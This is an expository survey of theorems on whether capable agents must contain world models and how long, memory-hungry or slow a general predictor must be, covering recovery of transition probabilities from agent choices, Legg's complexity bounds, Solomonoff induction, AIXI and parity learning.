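The first of these results, from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), concerns agents that cope with changes in their environment. The paper describes an environment by a causal model, which is a graph of which variables directly influence which others, together with the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. An experimenter alters some of the variables and tells the agent how. The agent then makes one decision, and a known utility function scores the result.

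Suppose an agent bets on whether a machine's warning light is on, without seeing the light. The light is normally on with probability 0.2, so the agent bets that it is off. The experimenter then switches the light on with probability q and otherwise leaves the machine alone. The light is now on with probability q + 0.2(1 − q), which passes 1/2 at q = 0.375. If we see an optimal agent change its bet at that value of q, we can set the probability that the light is on to 1/2 and solve for the normal probability, which gives 0.2.

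The experimenter then repeats the test after deliberately causing a fault in the machine. If the agent now changes its bet at q = 1/6, the light must come on with probability 0.4 when there is a fault. This also shows that the fault influences the light, because if the light caused the fault, deliberately creating a fault would leave the light's probability at 0.2.

Richens and Everitt proved that this approach works for almost all decision tasks of this kind. An agent's optimal decisions under every random mixture of such changes determine the graph and the probabilities for all variables that affect its utility. If each decision may fall short of the best expected utility by up to δ, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to δ for small δ, and the recovered graph may omit weak influences. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to find decisions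 that are nearly optimal after any such change.

The exceptions are finely balanced environments. For example, a variable might affect the spread of outcomes but not their average, so changing it never changes the best decision.

The main limitation is that the agent's decision must affect the utility directly, not by changing the environment. The result therefore covers classifying images and predicting prices, but not driving a car. Like the machine that stores k bits, the agent only answers questions.

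### One environment and many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about agents that control their environment. In the theorem, the environment stays fixed and the goal varies.

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a probability P that never changes. The agent always sees the current state and can reach any state from any other through some sequence of actions. A world model is an estimate of P for every combination of s, a and s′.

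The simplest goals require the agent to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. The depth of a sequence of these sub-goals is the number of sub-goals in it. A composite goal consists of several sequences, and the agent achieves it by completing any one of them. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

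The agent is a deterministic policy that takes the history and a goal and returns an action. Its failure rate is at most δ if, for every composite goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues make no assumption about how the agent works or how anyone trained it, and they don't require its preferences to be consistent. They proved that for any n above 1, such a policy determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability with

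> |P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

This theorem requires the agent to have less causal knowledge than the earlier one does. If each state records both the machine's fault and its warning light, the transition probabilities give the chance of every combination at the next step, but they usually don't show whether the fault turned on the light or the light caused the fault. An agent can plan for any goal without knowing which caused which, but it needs to know if someone tampers with the machine. *What Capable Agents Must Know* adds that transition probabilities also don't determine what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently.

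### How one choice reveals a probability

The proof of the theorem offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose a door opens with probability 0.3 each time the agent pushes it, and we want to recover this number from the agent's behaviour. We give it a goal with two alternatives:

- First take action a, then push the door ten times and have it open at most k times.
- First take action b, then push the door ten times and have it open more than k times.

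The agent commits itself to one alternative with its first action. It can always get back to the door and has no time limit, so nothing else in the environment affects its best chance of success. The number of openings follows a binomial distribution:

| k | At most k openings | More than k openings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 |

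An optimal agent starts with b when k is at most 2 and with a when k is 3 or more. The switch occurs at the median number of openings, so we estimate the probability as 3/10.

An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 may pick the less likely alternative if that alternative is at least half as likely as the other. It may do this at k = 2 and k = 3, but not at k = 1 or k = 4. It therefore first chooses "at most k" at k = 2, 3 or 4, which gives an estimate between 0.2 and 0.4.

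In general, let X be the number of successes in N attempts and let k* be the value at which the agent switches. The permitted failure rate implies that X ≤ k* and X ≥ k* each have probability at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). Suppose k* lies t standard deviations above the mean of X. By the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, the probability that X ≥ k* is then at most 1/(1 + t²). The same bound applies to X ≤ k* if k* lies t standard deviations below the mean. In either case, the lower and upper bounds together give t² ≤ 1/(1 − δ). X is binomial with mean NP and standard deviation √(NP(1 − P)), so k*/N differs from P by at most √(P(1 − P)/(N(1 − δ))). A goal with N attempts has depth n = 2N + 1, and substituting N = (n − 1)/2 gives the theorem.

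For each transition, the proof needs about as many goals as there are attempts. A binary search reduces this number, so with 50 attempts, six questions are enough to find a switching point. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transitions, so 6 × 2,000 = 12,000 questions would be enough to recover them all.

### Rare events, short horizons and single goals

For δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the agent makes 50 attempts, and the error bound is 0.075 for a transition with P = 0.5. For P = 0.01, the bound is 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. Even an optimal agent doesn't reveal such a rare transition through these goals. The chance of no successes in 50 attempts is 0.99^50, or about 0.61, so the agent would bet on no successes rather than at least one, just as it would if success were impossible. The procedure treats every probability below about 1.4% as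 zero.

Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent that handles only goals of limited depth, or that succeeds imperfectly, need not learn every rare transition. But their bound limits only the error of one procedure, so other goals may require the agent to learn more. For example, if a rare transition is the only route to some state, an agent that can reach every state must at least keep trying that transition when the state is its goal.

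The bound is also loose for nearly optimal agents. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks like δ/√n plus a term proportional to 1/n. An optimal agent reveals the median exactly, and the median is within 1 of the mean, so after 50 attempts the error is at most 0.02. At the other extreme, an agent that achieves only 1% of the best possible chance can reveal a probability of 0.5 to within 0.05, but it must do that well on goals of depth 20,001.

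If a goal has to be achieved immediately after the agent's first action, we can learn much less from its choices. Suppose the agent has to turn a light green at the next step and it presses A instead of B. Then A is at least as likely to work as B, but the probabilities could be 90% and 10%, or 0.2% and 0.1%. Richens and colleagues proved that an optimal policy for all such goals puts no limit on any transition probability. In a world where every action has the same effect, any choice is optimal, and the shared probabilities can have any value. The argument also works without exact ties, because we can mix the true probabilities with a large share of a distribution that is the same for all actions, and every comparison between actions stays the same.

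Longer goals avoid this problem because they let us compare a transition's success with its own failure. Even a bet between one success and one failure shows whether P is above or below 1/2.

The number of goals matters as well as their depth. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* measures how much we learn about a completely unknown environment from one optimal policy for a single reward function. For almost any environment and any reward that isn't constant, exactly one deterministic policy is optimal. Relabelling the actions in a state can turn an environment where one policy is optimal into an equally likely one where another is. With m actions in each of n states, each of the mⁿ policies is therefore optimal in an equal share of environments, so learning which one is optimal gives exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment.

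For 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits, while describing the environment takes 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 separate probabilities. We may therefore learn very little about a system's world from its perfect performance at one task. This is consistent with the result about immediate goals, because the 46 bits can consist entirely of facts about which action is better.

### Testing the recovery procedure

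Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of their procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states, 5 actions and at most 5 possible outcomes for each action in each state. Each goal in this version offers the agent a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures. For example, if a door opens with probability 0.8, an optimal agent prefers one failure (probability 0.2) to ten successes in a row (0.107), but prefers the ten successes to two failures in a row (0.04). Solving P¹⁰ = (1 − P)^1.5, where 1.5 is halfway between one failure and two, gives an estimate of about 0.79 for the probability that the door opens.

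They trained the agents on random walks of 500 to 10,000 steps, with ten agents for each length. The mean errors in the recovered probabilities were as follows for three of the lengths:

| Training steps | Goals of depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

The agents failed completely at some goals at every amount of training and every depth, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The mean error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the greatest depth at which an agent's average failure rate was at most 4%. This suggests that good average performance may be enough in practice.

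Deeper goals hardly reduced the error for an agent trained for only 500 steps. The remaining error was presumably in the agent's own model, because each agent had built an explicit model from its random walk and planned with it. Richens and colleagues note that if an agent is nearly optimal according to its own world model, rather than in the real world, their procedure returns the agent's model.

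The recovery procedure used only the agents' choices, so the experiment is a fair test of whether the procedure can extract a model. But the agents were designed to have models, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent trained without one would acquire one.

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) recovers world models from agents that have no explicit model. It uses their Q-values, which are estimates of the total future reward from taking each action. In Reacher, a simulation of a two-jointed arm whose fingertip has to reach a target, four training goals were enough to recover an accurate model of how the arm moves. Agents that scored higher also tended to have more accurate recovered models, and policies trained inside those models did better on three new goals. The agents in this comparison had networks of different sizes, so a larger network may have improved both the scores and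 the models. Q-values are also more informative than actions, because they show how much better one action is than another.

### Random choices and hidden states

The original theorem requires a deterministic policy and a fully visible environment. Cifuentes (2026) removed both conditions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. He works at Dovetail, Altair's research group.

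A policy that chooses at random reveals less, because it can split its choices between the alternatives. An agent that tosses a coin between actions a and b has a 50% chance of picking the right one, whatever the door's probability is. Its chance of success is 1/2, which is at least half of the best possible chance, even though the agent contains no information about the door. Cifuentes's result excludes this agent by requiring δ to be below 1/2. The recovery map then looks for the point where the agent becomes more likely to start with a than with b. For δ = 0.1, 50 attempts and P = 0.5, his bound on the error is about 0.12, compared with 0.075 for a deterministic policy.

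The theorem also holds when the agent sees only partial or noisy observations of the state, even if every state looks the same, because the goals still refer to the true states and have no time limit. An agent that moves at random will eventually reach the door and push it the required number of times, so it needs no knowledge to carry out either alternative. It needs to know P only to make the right first choice. Cifuentes points out that such an agent can achieve a goal without ever finding out that it has done so. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. The theorem might also fail if success counted for less the longer it took.

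Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, recover a model of the observations themselves. (A POMDP is a decision process whose states are partly hidden.) They assume that the environment can return to its starting point, so they can recreate a history of observations and test the agent in the same situation again. Recreating a history exactly can take a very long time. If each observation is a fair coin toss, a particular series of 20 comes up about once in a million attempts. They therefore also accept histories that lead to approximately the same belief about the hidden state, which adds a small, bounded error but exponentially reduces the data needed.

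Cifuentes also simplified the goals, proving that two alternatives, a run of successes or a run of failures, are enough for deterministic agents with δ below 1/2. The original goal for 50 attempts, written out in full, lists 2^50 (about 10^15) alternative sequences. With the simpler goals, the number of goals an agent must be competent at grows exponentially with depth, while the number of all composite goals grows doubly exponentially. For a fixed δ, the error also shrinks faster, in proportion to (log n)/n instead of 1/√n.

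### Competence at only some tasks

A limit on the failure rate that applies to every goal is hard to meet. If an agent loses 1% of its chance of success each time it repeats some subtask, then after 230 repetitions it has less than 10% of the best possible chance. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that for any limit δ below 1, every non-optimal deterministic policy based only on the current state and the goal exceeds the limit on some sufficiently deep goal. This weakens the claim that any δ below 1 yields an arbitrarily accurate model as n grows, because agents that stay within the limit at every depth may have to be optimal. However, the proof doesn't cover agents that remember their history, and goals that involve counting usually require memory.

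Lu and colleagues instead test competence separately for each transition. Their goals offer a choice between exactly r successes and exactly r + 1 successes in a fixed number of attempts. An optimal agent's choice shows whether P is above or below (r + 1)/(n + 1), so the series of choices places P between two neighbouring marks on an evenly spaced scale. For δ below 1/2, and for transitions that pass their test, they prove that

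> |P̂ − P| ≤ 1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ).

For δ = 0.1, n = 101 and P = 0.5, this gives 0.037, about half the original bound. But the second term doesn't shrink as the goals get deeper, so for these values of δ and P, the original bound is tighter above a depth of about 530.

A simulated maze with 625 cells had a key and a door at transitions that had passed the test, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it. The agent reliably fetched the key and unlocked the door, but often got stuck in loops when it had to write on the paper. This agent, too, planned with an explicit model that it had built from limited experience.

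To decide whether a transition passes the test, the tester needs its true probability or a good estimate, which Lu and colleagues suggest getting from a simulator or recorded data. The test is therefore better suited to checking where an agent's knowledge is reliable than to learning about the world from the agent. Lu and colleagues also prove that when a policy fails at a set of goals, a false model of the world can make it look competent at them, so behaviour alone can't identify the true model for those goals.

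*What Capable Agents Must Know* relaxes the condition in another way. It keeps a specified set of test goals, but the agent only has to do well on average over them. This is closer to what Richens and colleagues saw in their experiment, although a good average on ordinary tasks still doesn't guarantee a good average on the test goals.

### What the theorem leaves open

A lookup table can satisfy the theorem. For the environment with 2,000 transitions and goals with 50 attempts, a table could store the correct first action for every transition and every k from 0 to 50 in 102,000 bits. About 400 more entries would give the action to take in each state to reach any other. This table passes all the tests the proof uses, and we can calculate the transition probabilities from it, but it never predicts anything or compares two plans. The theorem therefore proves an information claim, the weakest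 of the three kinds of claim about structure.

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they have proved that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. They also give a good reason to think that the agent, rather than the decoder, contains the model. The same short decoding procedure works for every agent and environment that meets the assumptions, so it can't have the details of a particular environment built in. But the tester supplies the list of states and actions, so the procedure can't reveal how an agent divides up the world.

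They then argue that a neural network's activations must encode the model, because the policy is a function of the activations. This is true of the activations over all possible goals taken together. For any one goal, the network only has to answer one bet, so an engineer who examines a single run may find no model in the activations.

A conference poster for *General agents need world models*, by Richens, Abel and colleagues, concludes that there is no "model-free path to AGI". In reinforcement learning, model-free training doesn't build an explicit model of the environment. The theorem shows that if such training produces a sufficiently general agent, we can extract a model of the environment from that agent. It doesn't show that such training must fail.

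The bound also contains no term for time, memory or program length. For a deterministic world, where every P is 0 or 1, the error is zero whether the next state follows from a one-line rule or from a calculation that takes a year. Richens and colleagues conclude that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its environment. This is reasonable when the recovery map needs few questions, because a quick way to train the agent would then also be a quick way to learn the model. But the conclusion applies only to training and sets no minimum on the computation a finished agent needs for each decision.

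The most doubtful assumption is that a generally intelligent agent would be good at these goals. A careful driver can avoid skidding for years without being able to judge whether 50 hard stops on a wet road would cause more than three skids. Richens and colleagues reply that the proof needs only a small set of simple goals and that other sets probably work too. They add that an animal in nature may have to succeed at such tasks without practice because failure could kill it. Cifuentes's goals with two alternatives strengthen this reply. But these goals are still bets about repeated events, and nobody has proved the same result for an ordinary set of tasks such as cooking, driving and writing software.

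The first action also comes before the agent can experiment. An agent that can learn any environment within an hour, but starts without knowing which one it is in, may choose the wrong alternative and fail. The theorem covers an agent that knows a single environment thoroughly but may leave out this fast learner, which would be more intelligent by many definitions.

### When the agent has to find out where it is

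The earlier theorems, including Ceriscioli and Mohan's 2025 extension of Richens and Everitt's result to sequential decisions, assume that the agent is told which environment or task it faces. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that have to work this out from experience as they go.

Suppose someone has swapped the wires of the two buttons in some lifts. The agent can tell from its first ride which kind of lift it is in. Later it is on the ground floor with a request for floor 3, and the correct button depends on the wiring. If its memory were the same in both kinds of lift, it would press each button with the same probability in both, so it would often be wrong in at least one of them. Yamin and colleagues proved that if a policy is close enough to optimal in two environments, its memories, or their probabilities, must differ between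 the two when it reaches a point where the correct action depends on which environment it is in.

The theorem also sets a minimum on how different the memories must be. Suppose a nearly optimal policy always reaches the ground floor, pressing the wrong button there would lower the expected total reward by at least 0.5, and the agent's total is at most 0.05 below the best possible in either lift. If both kinds of lift are equally common, someone who could see the agent's memory at the ground floor could then correctly identify the lift at least 90% of the time.

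The theorem is about the agent's internal state and holds for any kind of memory. It resembles Wentworth's result about regulators that learn their task late, but the memory only has to distinguish between environments where different actions are best. The theorem also doesn't require the memory to contain anything that could predict the effects of a new action.

Yamin and colleagues' second theorem does recover local transition probabilities from the agent's memory. It adds a set of test goals whose values depend on what happens at the next step, and assumes that the memory contains enough information to estimate the value of every action for each goal. If the goals are varied enough, those values are already predictions of the next state in another form. The theorem shows that a decoder can turn them into a model of the environment, but the assumption already contains most of that model.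 Good performance on the original tasks forces the agent to remember which lift it is in, but doesn't by itself guarantee that its memory contains the other information the theorem assumes.

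## Proving how long the program must be

None of the recovery theorems sets a minimum length for an agent's program. Shane Legg's 2006 paper *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* proves such a minimum for a simpler task, predicting the next bit of a sequence. A program that can learn to predict every sequence up to a certain complexity must itself have about that complexity. The proof relies on no unproved assumptions and places no restriction on how the program works.

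### What the predictor has to do

A predictor here is a program that reads any finite string of 0s and 1s, outputs a guess for the next bit, and halts. It learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes in predicting that sequence. Legg puts no limit on its running time, its memory, or the number of mistakes it makes before it stops making them.

Each sequence is infinite and is the output of some program. The complexity K(ω) of a sequence ω is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Let Cₙ be the set of sequences with complexity at most n. Ability at level n means learning every sequence in Cₙ.

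A predictor can be far simpler than a sequence it learns. One that always guesses 0 will learn a sequence that begins with a million random bits and continues with 0s forever, because it makes about half a million mistakes and then no more. A short program that looks for repetition can likewise learn a sequence that repeats the same million random bits forever. These examples raise the question of whether some short program could learn every sequence in Cₙ for a very large n.

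### The sequence that always does the opposite

For any predictor p, we can construct a sequence on which p guesses every bit wrong. We run p on the empty string and take the opposite of its guess as the first bit. We then run p on that bit, take the opposite of its new guess as the second bit, and so on.

If p guesses that the last bit will repeat, and starts by guessing 0, the opposite sequence is 101010… If p instead guesses the bit from two places back, and starts by guessing 0 twice, the opposite sequence is 11001100… In each case p never learns the sequence, though another short predictor easily could.

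The lower bound takes three more steps:

- A program for the opposite sequence ω′ needs only the shortest program for p and a fixed piece of code that runs it and flips each guess. If that code takes c bits, K(ω′) ≤ K(p) + c.
- Suppose p learns every sequence in Cₙ. It doesn't learn ω′, so ω′ is not in Cₙ and K(ω′) > n.
- Together these give n < K(p) + c, so K(p) > n − c.

K(p) is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions as p, so the bound holds however p is written. The constant c depends on the reference machine but not on p or n. If c were 100 bits, a predictor that learned every sequence of complexity up to 10,000 bits would need to be more than 9,900 bits long.

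Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, traces the underlying argument to Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's search for a universal formal method of induction. Putnam showed that no computable method can detect every computable pattern. Legg added a measure, in bits, of how long the program must be.

Allowing the predictor to give probabilities doesn't help. *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (Leshem, 2026) proves that for every computable predictor of this kind, some computable sequence gives it at least a one-third chance of error at every step. Each bit of the sequence is chosen by estimating the predictor's probability of a 1 to within 1/6 and taking whichever bit looks less likely. Finer estimates raise this minimum chance of error arbitrarily close to one half.

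Legg argues that the bound extends to agents that act for rewards, because they too have to predict. For example, an environment might reward an agent for each bit it guesses correctly. An agent that, from some point on, earns every reward, whichever sequence in Cₙ the environment uses, is a predictor, so its program needs about n bits. But the required level of performance must apply to each environment separately, because an agent with a high Legg–Hutter score may still fail in complex environments.

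### A predictor that almost meets the bound

Legg also describes a predictor for Cₙ that is only slightly longer than the minimum. It stores one number, h, the count of programs of at most n bits that print an infinite sequence. After seeing k bits, it runs all programs of at most n bits in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 bits. It ignores any whose output disagrees with the bits seen so far, and takes the first remaining program in a fixed order. Its guess is bit k + 1 of that program's output.

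Some programs print a long string and then stop, and these may mislead the predictor at first. But there are only finitely many of them, so once k is large enough, the h programs that get that far are exactly the ones that never stop. The predictor makes no more mistakes once it has also seen enough bits to tell their sequences apart.

Without h, the predictor could not determine when to stop waiting, because a program that has stopped printing might still print another bit. Since h is less than 2^(n+1), it takes about n + 1 bits to write, plus 2 log₂(n + 1) bits to mark where the number ends. For n = 1,000, that is about 1,021 bits, plus a fixed amount of code. The upper and lower bounds therefore differ only by a constant and a term that grows like log n.

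The lower bound also implies that no short program can calculate h from n. If one could, the predictor could use it instead of storing h, and would then be shorter than the bound allows. So although this predictor exists for every n, no general method can construct it.

### Why the hard sequences are slow

Legg also proved that one fixed, short program learns every sequence for which some program prints the first n bits in fewer than 2^n steps, for all large enough n. This greatly changes what the length bound means in practice. After seeing n bits, the predictor runs every program of at most n bits for 2^(n+1) steps, then copies the first one whose output agrees with what it has seen. It doesn't need h, because it limits how long each program runs.

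The limit of 2^n steps could be replaced with 2^(2^n), or any other computable function of n, and the predictor would still have a fixed length. The sequences that require long predictors are therefore ones that no physical computer could print for long, because some of their bits would take more steps to compute than there are atoms in the observable universe.

If the environment class contains only sequences that something could feasibly generate, the minimum length no longer grows with n. However, the short predictor is extremely slow. After 100 bits, it runs about 2^101 programs for 2^101 steps each, or about 6 × 10^60 steps for one guess. Legg saw that limiting only the sequences makes the question of program length trivial. He suggested also limiting the predictors' resources and asking how quickly they learn. He expected this to be much harder to analyse.

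The opposite-sequence argument also works for classes of programs with limited resources, as long as flipping a bit takes little computation. Leshem considers primitive recursive predictors, which are roughly programs that fix the number of repetitions of each loop before starting it. He constructs a computable predictor whose average error is eventually no worse than that of any predictor in this class, on any sequence. He also proves that no predictor in the class can do this. If one could, its opposite sequence would be primitive recursive too, and some other member of the class would predict it perfectly. A program that matches the whole class must therefore use more computation than the class allows.

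### The limit on certifying a predictor

Legg's second theorem limits what can be proved about particular predictors. It applies to any consistent formal system (a set of axioms and rules of proof) that can express statements of the form "predictor p learns every sequence in Cₙ". When n is above some threshold, the system cannot prove any such statement, although infinitely many of them are true.

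The argument uses a program that goes through all possible proofs in order. It stops at the first proof that some predictor learns every sequence in Cₙ, and prints that predictor. The program contains the axioms, a proof checker and the number n, so its length is a constant plus about 2 log₂ n bits. If it ever stopped, it would be a description of a predictor that, by the first theorem, has no description of n − c bits or less. For large n the program is shorter than n − c bits, which is a contradiction, so it never finds such a proof.

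Suppose the axioms and the checker take 800 bits and c is 100. The contradiction then arises for every n from 920 up, because 920 is the smallest n for which n − 100 exceeds 800 + 2 log₂ n (820 against about 819.7). Legg estimates a threshold of around 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and reference machine.

The argument assumes that what the system proves about predictors is true. If the system can also prove Legg's first theorem, it only needs to be consistent, because a proof that p learns Cₙ would let it prove contradictory statements about K(p). The result is closely related to Gregory Chaitin's incompleteness theorem. In Choi's summary, for a large enough c, no formal system can prove that a specific object has complexity at least c. A proof that p learns every sequence in Cₙ would establish such a lower bound for p.

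This rules out certifying a given system at a level above the threshold, even if its designers chose it because it looked easy to analyse. Several other kinds of statement remain provable:

- For every n, some predictor learns all of Cₙ.
- For every n, each predictor that does so has a complexity above n − c.
- A given predictor doesn't reach level n, if its program is shorter than n − c bits.
- A given predictor learns some easier class, such as the sequences that the short predictor with deadlines can learn.

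One can write a finite list of programs that must include a successful predictor. For n = 1,000, the list has one program for each of about 2 × 10^301 possible values of h. The program with the right value works, but no proof can identify it.

Like Rice's theorem, Legg's limit doesn't rule out a structure theorem, which covers every system at a given level, but it can make such a theorem difficult to apply. To conclude that a particular network has structure S, an engineer must first establish that the network reaches level L. If L requires success on every sequence in Cₙ for n far above 1,000, no proof can establish this. A level that covers a fixed number of steps avoids the problem, at least in principle.

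Legg concluded that we cannot use mathematics to discover extremely powerful learning algorithms. This conclusion seems too broad, because his theorem applies to a level that includes sequences nobody could ever compute. A system might be extremely powerful in every environment that could physically exist without reaching that level.

### Ideals with short definitions

The length bound appears to conflict with Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. The method gives every computable hypothesis about where the data come from an initial weight of about 2^(−K), where K is the hypothesis's complexity, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. Its prediction is the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions.

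This average, called the universal mixture, predicts well whichever hypothesis is true. Suppose the true hypothesis starts with a weight of 2^(−100). The mixture then assigns any data at least 2^(−100) times the probability that the true hypothesis does. If we score each prediction by its log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, the mixture's total loss is at most 100 bits more than the true hypothesis's, however many predictions are made.

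Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010), in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, point out that general-purpose learners of this kind fit easily in 100 lines of Python, given infinite computing power. This is consistent with Legg's theorem, which covers only predictors that finish each guess, because this program would never finish one. They add that the existence of this ideal learner doesn't settle whether an equally general algorithm could run on realistic hardware.

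AIXI, the policy with the highest Legg–Hutter score, adds actions by choosing the one with the highest expected future reward according to a universal mixture of environments. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how far these ideals are from being computable. A quantity is computable if a program can calculate it to any chosen accuracy. It is limit computable if a program can produce a series of guesses that converge on it, even though we may never know how close the current guess is.

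Solomonoff's predictions are limit computable but not computable. AIXI, as Hutter originally defined it for an unlimited future, is not even limit computable, for two reasons. First, two actions may have exactly the same value. A program that computes better and better approximations of these values can never confirm the tie, so it may switch between the two actions forever. Second, the original formula for an action's value assumes that the environment never stops producing output, which is hard to determine.

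Leike and Hutter removed the second problem by calculating the value recursively, one step at a time. They avoided ties by accepting any action whose value is within ε of the best. The resulting agent is limit computable, but finding its actions can still be as hard as solving the halting problem. By contrast, near-optimal planning is computable in a computable environment that the agent knows, so the remaining difficulty comes from having to consider every environment.

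A real system can only approximate the mixture. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) proves that every fixed computable predictor eventually falls behind the mixture by an amount that grows without limit. If the mixture generates the data, the predictor's expected extra log loss after H bits is at least 0.68wH − 1, where w is the mixture's weight for a sequence that always takes the bit the predictor finds less likely. If w is one millionth, each extra bit of loss may take about 1.5 million bits of data, so the gap can stay small for a long time.

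A predictor can have a small average gap and still fail completely in a rare environment. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) study predictors whose expected loss is at most η bits more than the mixture's. Their extra squared error is at most proportional to η when averaged over environments by weight, but it can be proportional to η × 2^K in a single environment of complexity K.

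For example, take a predictor that copies the mixture except after one opening string, to which the mixture gives a probability of 2^(−20). After that string, the predictor guesses at random 1,048 times. This adds at most 1,048/2^20, or about 0.001 bits, to its average loss. In an environment that always begins with that string, however, the predictor always makes those 1,048 random guesses. Legg's bound applies to predictors that must succeed on every sequence, so a good average score isn't enough for the bound to apply to a system.

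### AIXItl and the price of a short program

Hutter's *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* also describes AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI. AIXItl competes with every policy whose program has at most l bits and takes at most time t per step, provided that the policy reports how much reward it expects and has a short enough proof that it never overestimates. At each step, AIXItl runs all the policies that qualify and takes the action of the one that reports the highest value. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* calls this the "best vote" idea.

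There are about 2^l programs to run, so each step takes time proportional to t × 2^l. For l = 100, 2^l is about 1.27 × 10^30. If each program runs for a millisecond, a single step takes about 4 × 10^19 years. A billion computers working in parallel would still need 40 billion years, almost three times the age of the universe. A 100-bit program is only about a dozen characters of text, which is far too short for most useful programs.

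Before its first action, AIXItl must also search through all proofs up to some length P, which takes time proportional to P² × 2^P. Even with a limit of 100 bits, the search would take about 10^34 steps, and a real proof about a program would be much longer.

AIXItl's program can be short, since it needs only a fixed piece of code and the limits on time, program length and proof length. Limiting the running time of the competing programs keeps AIXItl short but makes it extremely slow, as with Legg's predictor with deadlines. The factor of 2^l in its running time comes from this particular method, and nobody has proved that every method must have it. Smith's argument for a similar minimum amount of computation relies on his unproved assumption about ciphers.

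### Does a longer program mean more ability?

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Complexity and Intelligence* criticises a similar inference about the halting problem. A program that can decide whether any given program of up to N bits halts must itself have about N bits. It doesn't follow that making a program more complex makes it more capable, since adding random bits does the first without the second. A program of only 400 bits might also simulate a universe in which a civilisation evolves and does mathematics.

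The same criticism applies especially to Legg's lower bound, because the proof uses very little of the assumption that p learns. Every guess p makes about the opposite sequence is wrong, so the proof would still work if we assumed only that p makes at least one correct guess on every sequence in Cₙ. A useless predictor can meet that condition by storing slightly more than n random bits, guessing them in order whatever it observes, and then always guessing 0. The only sequence on which it is never right is the exact opposite of its guesses, which is too complex to be in Cₙ. The bound gives this predictor and a true learner of Cₙ the same minimum length.

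Another of Legg's theorems does depend on learning. For every n, there is a single sequence, of complexity only slightly above n, that no predictor shorter than n bits can learn. Each bit of the sequence is the opposite of what the current leader guesses, where the leader is the short predictor with the fewest mistakes so far. Suppose one of the short predictors made only five mistakes. Then every leader would have at most five mistakes before it guessed, and would make another by guessing. Each predictor could therefore lead at most six times, which is impossible because there are finitely many short predictors and infinitely many steps. The same argument rules out any other finite number of mistakes, so every short predictor makes infinitely many.

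The theorem already accounts for the fact that a short program can learn a great deal from data. The predictor has access to the whole history and can store any amount of it, and only its initial program counts towards the bound. The required bits must therefore be information that the predictor can't get by observing the sequence. In Legg's construction, they record how many programs run forever, which has little to do with what people usually mean by knowledge of the world.

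Trained networks are also far too large for the bound to constrain them in practice. A network with 100 billion 16-bit parameters takes 1.6 × 10^12 bits to write down, so its size is compatible with learning Cₙ for n up to roughly that number. Its complexity may be much lower, because the training code, data and random seed together also describe it.

A more relevant measure would count both length and computation. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines one as the length of the shortest additional input that lets a system, from its current state, reach a required performance within a fixed computation budget. Under a realistic budget, a short program that needs 10^60 steps per guess would not qualify, whereas a longer program that stores useful intermediate results might. But proving that every program within the budget must be long requires a lower bound on running time, to show that no short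 program is fast enough.

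## Proving how much time and memory are needed

For most abilities that an intelligent system might need, researchers can prove good lower bounds on running time only by relying on unproved assumptions. Memory is easier to bound, because one can count the states that a system must tell apart, as in the k-bit task. The strongest results about learning therefore concern memory, and they need no such assumptions.

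### Memory for learning from examples

In a problem called parity learning, a learner has to find out which of n switches control a lamp. The lamp is on when an odd number of the controlling switches are up. The learner sees a stream of examples, each showing a random setting of all n switches and whether the lamp is on.

Suppose a lamp is on when an odd number of the switches that control it are up. There are three switches, and the lamp is on when only 1 and 2 are up, on when only 2 and 3 are up, and off when all three are up. The first and last settings differ only in switch 3, so switch 3 controls the lamp. The second example then rules out switch 2, and the first shows that switch 1 also controls the lamp. Gaussian elimination, the standard method, treats each example as an equation and combines equations in this way. For n switches, it needs about n + 1 examples and (n + 1)² bits of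 memory, according to *Time-Space Tradeoffs for Learning from Small Test Spaces* (2017). Another method is to guess a set of switches, test it on new examples, and try the next set if it fails. This takes little more than n bits of memory but may take about 2^n examples.

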